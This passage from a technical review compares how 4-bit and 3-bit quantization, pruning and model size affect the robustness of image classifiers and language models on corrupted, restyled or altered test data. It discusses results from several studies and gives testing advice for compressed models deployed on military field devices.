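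The researchers then tested the models on severely corrupted ImageNet pictures and on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For PACS, they trained each model on three styles and tested it on the fourth. The table shows the results for DeiT-Small, which has about 22 million parameters, with its score after a repair in the last column.

| Test | Full precision | 4-bit | Points lost | 4-bit with repair |
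|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 79.9 | 78.9 | 0.9 | – |
| Familiar PACS styles | 96.4 | 96.4 | 0.0 | – |
| Sketches, an unfamiliar style | 68.6 | 64.6 | 4.0 | 65.7 |
| Low contrast | 39.5 | 33.8 | 5.6 | 36.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.2 | 28.9 | 4.3 | 29.3 |
| Shot noise | 30.4 | 26.3 | 4.1 | 26.7 |
| Impulse noise | 32.8 | 28.9 | 3.9 | 29.2 |

The quantized model did fall below the line on sketches. Quantization did not change its accuracy on familiar styles, so the line predicts no loss on sketches, but its accuracy on them fell by 4 points.

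The loss on low-contrast pictures was about six times the loss on ordinary ones. Without scores from many other models, it's unclear how much of the low-contrast loss would be predicted by accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Reducing DeiT-Small to 3 bits lowered its accuracy much more on corrupted pictures than on ordinary ones. Its average over the four corruptions was 34.0 percent at full precision, 29.5 percent at 4 bits and 12.1 percent at 3 bits. At 3 bits it still scored 73.6 percent on ordinary pictures, a loss of 6 points, which a team that tested only on ordinary pictures might accept. At 2 bits the model failed on ordinary pictures too, scoring 4.6 percent.

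Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues tabulated only the worst cases, so typical losses at 4 bits are probably smaller. Their results also can't show whether quantization harms small models more, because some models were compressed much less than others. DeiT-Tiny, the smallest model, lost only 1.4 points on cartoons and 1.3 on paintings. But its file shrank by just a quarter, from 21.1 to 15.6 megabytes, while DeiT-Small's shrank by more than two thirds, so much of DeiT-Tiny evidently stayed at higher precision. ResNet-50 lost almost nothing, but its file hardly shrank either.

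### Repairing a quantized model

The proposed repair, Recti-Q, leaves the quantized network unchanged and trains a small correction to its final layer. It works like the LoRA corrections that Stein and colleagues used to train an image editor on camouflage. For the corruption tests, the researchers trained the correction on 5 percent of the ImageNet training pictures, none of them corrupted. The correction recovered 48 percent of the loss on low-contrast images and 29 percent of the loss on sketches, but only 7 to 10 percent of the losses on noisy images.

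A 6-kilobyte version of the correction regained 0.8 of the 4 points lost on sketches, and a unit could send a file that small over a slow radio link in seconds. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues don't claim that the correction helps with objects outside the original list of classes, so it wouldn't teach a drone to recognize a new vehicle.

One result suggests that the correction does more than undo the damage from quantization. On pictures with impulse noise, quantization had lowered ResNet-50's score by only 0.15 points, yet the correction raised it by 7.4. The full-precision model might gain as much from the same extra training. If so, some of the apparent repair in the other tests is a general improvement, and the quantized model would still trail the full-precision one if both were corrected. Adding the correction to both versions of each model would settle this.

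### Altered mathematics questions

*Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) compares language models on school mathematics problems and on altered versions of them. Such alterations include changing the numbers or adding an irrelevant sentence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Version | Original | Altered | Points lost |
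|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 | full precision | 84.7 | 68.3 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | full precision | 83.5 | 67.1 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 8-bit | 84.0 | 66.8 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | pruned | 51.9 | 35.2 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | full precision | 95.4 | 82.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 8-bit | 95.7 | 82.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | full precision | 95.1 | 83.6 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 8-bit | 92.9 | 80.0 | 12.9 |

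Srivastava and colleagues conclude that larger models are inherently more robust, but they don't adjust for ordinary accuracy. The 3- and 8-billion-parameter models both started near 84 percent and lost 16.4 points. The 32- and 70-billion-parameter models both started near 95 percent and lost 12.7 and 11.5 points, respectively. Size therefore made little or no difference between models with similar starting accuracy. Four models from two families provide only limited evidence, but the pattern looks much more like accuracy on the line than a separate weakness of small models.

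Storing parameters in 8 bits did little harm, but pruning did a great deal. Most of the damage from pruning appeared on the original problems, where the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 83.5 to 51.9 percent. Altering the problems then lowered the pruned and unpruned models' scores by about the same number of points, which was a third of the pruned model's score and a fifth of the unpruned model's.

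A line through the four full-precision models, on the stretched scale, predicts that a model scoring 51.9 percent on the original problems would get about 40 percent of the altered ones right. The pruned model got 35.2 percent, so it may be slightly below the line. A pruned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fell from 30.3 to 25.4 percent, almost exactly as the line predicts. Pruning therefore seems to have made these models less capable in general more than it made them specially sensitive to altered questions. (Four models are a weak basis for a line, particularly one that has to extend so far below their scores.)

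The mathematics scores may even overstate the pruned models' abilities, because in most cases the retraining after pruning used problems from the same mathematics collection. On science and common-sense questions, the pruned models often produced nonsense. The pruned Llama also scored zero on two tests of finding mistakes in worked solutions, where the unpruned model scored 24.2 and 11.0. The narrow retraining had apparently restored the ability to solve mathematics problems but not these other skills.

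### Fewer bits in language models

Srivastava and colleagues tried the altered questions only on 8-bit versions, but field devices often use 4-bit ones. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) applied the same simple 4-bit rounding to two Qwen3 models and tested them on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 49.6 to 39.6 percent, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's fell from 67.7 to 60.8 percent. Guessing would score about 25 percent, so the smaller model lost 41 percent of its above-chance score and the larger one lost 16 percent.

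This is good evidence that very small language models have less room for compression, though it doesn't show what happens when the questions are also unfamiliar. The rounding was cruder than the methods most developers use, which correct some of the errors.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Both models scored about the same at 6 bits as at 8 bits because new mistakes and new correct answers roughly cancelled out, but the smaller model changed 16 percent of its answers and the larger one 10 percent.

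A larger model in 4 bits can still be a better choice than a smaller one in 16 bits. On the original mathematics problems, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in 4 bits scored 94.7 percent and took up 9.4 gigabytes, while the 7-billion-parameter version in 16 bits scored 91.8 percent and took up 15 gigabytes. An engineer with a fixed amount of memory should therefore test both options. The tests should include unfamiliar questions, because Srivastava and colleagues did not test 4-bit models on the altered problems.

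The quantization method matters as well as the number of bits. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared two common methods, AWQ and GPTQ, on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model from 2023. AWQ uses sample text to find the parameters that most affect the output and protects them from rounding. GPTQ rounds parameters in turn and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error.

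At 4 bits, neither method noticeably lowered accuracy on MMLU, a standard test covering 57 subjects. A second test used text in unusual styles, such as Shakespearean English, and questions about things outside the model's knowledge. AWQ preserved the model's score on this test at both 4 and 3 bits, while GPTQ lowered it significantly. As with the image classifiers, the ordinary test did not reveal this loss at 4 bits. The GPTQ version mostly failed by giving wrong answers to questions about unknown things at 4 bits, and by refusing to answer at 3 bits.

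### A smaller model that did better

Lu and colleagues also found a case in which the smaller model was more robust. Without example answers in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was nearly twice as accurate as the 13-billion-parameter one on questions outside its knowledge. The smaller model also refused to answer more often.

Both can be true if accuracy counts only the questions a model answers. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions right, but the larger one answers 80 and the smaller one only 40. The larger model's accuracy is then 25 percent and the smaller model's is 50 percent. The study's main accuracy measure for this test leaves out refusals, so a similar effect may explain part of the result.

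The smaller model's caution could still be useful, since "I don't know" is a better response to an unfamiliar code word than a confident guess. But a model that also refuses questions it could have answered is less useful, so a fair test has to count both kinds of refusal. The result comes from one pair of old models, which is enough to show that a larger model is not always more robust, but not that small models are generally more cautious.

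### Which causes matter, and where

The evidence that a low parameter count alone makes a model brittle is weak. In mathematics and in most of the image tests, ordinary accuracy explains much of the difference between small and large models. The DINOv2 results are the best evidence that size has some effect of its own, at least under heavy changes to an image. None of these studies compared object detectors or speech recognizers in this way, so the question is still open for two of the main military uses.

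The evidence that compression makes models brittle is stronger. For image classifiers, 4-bit storage can cause losses that ordinary tests miss, and 3-bit storage can cause very large ones. For language models, 8-bit storage seems fairly safe, the effect of 4-bit storage depends on the method and the model, and pruning can ruin a model. There is also good evidence that narrow pretraining and narrow fine-tuning make image models brittle. Small models are more likely to have these problems because engineers compress and specialize models to fit them onto small devices.

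Civilian tests are probably a fair guide to ordinary changes of place and weather. The satellite and fog results suggest that a team choosing between two uncompressed detectors should usually prefer the one that is more accurate on familiar images. The effect of a new camera may be harder to predict. The hospital slides differed mainly in staining and imaging equipment, and models that were equally accurate on familiar images performed very differently on them. Replacing one thermal camera with another could have a similar effect.

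These benchmarks are less useful for predicting how a model handles deliberate deception, because an opponent can look for the changes that hurt that particular model most. They also use the same list of classes in training and testing, so they don't cover unknown vehicles or new code words. In the image tests, a model has to name an object that is usually large and clear, not find a small one.

A military team can avoid much of this uncertainty by running the exact compressed model it plans to use and the full-precision version on the same unfamiliar pictures, then counting the answers that change. If compression turns 8 percent of the answers from right to wrong and corrects another 4 percent, accuracy falls by 4 percentage points, and about 600 independent pictures would usually be enough to detect the drop.
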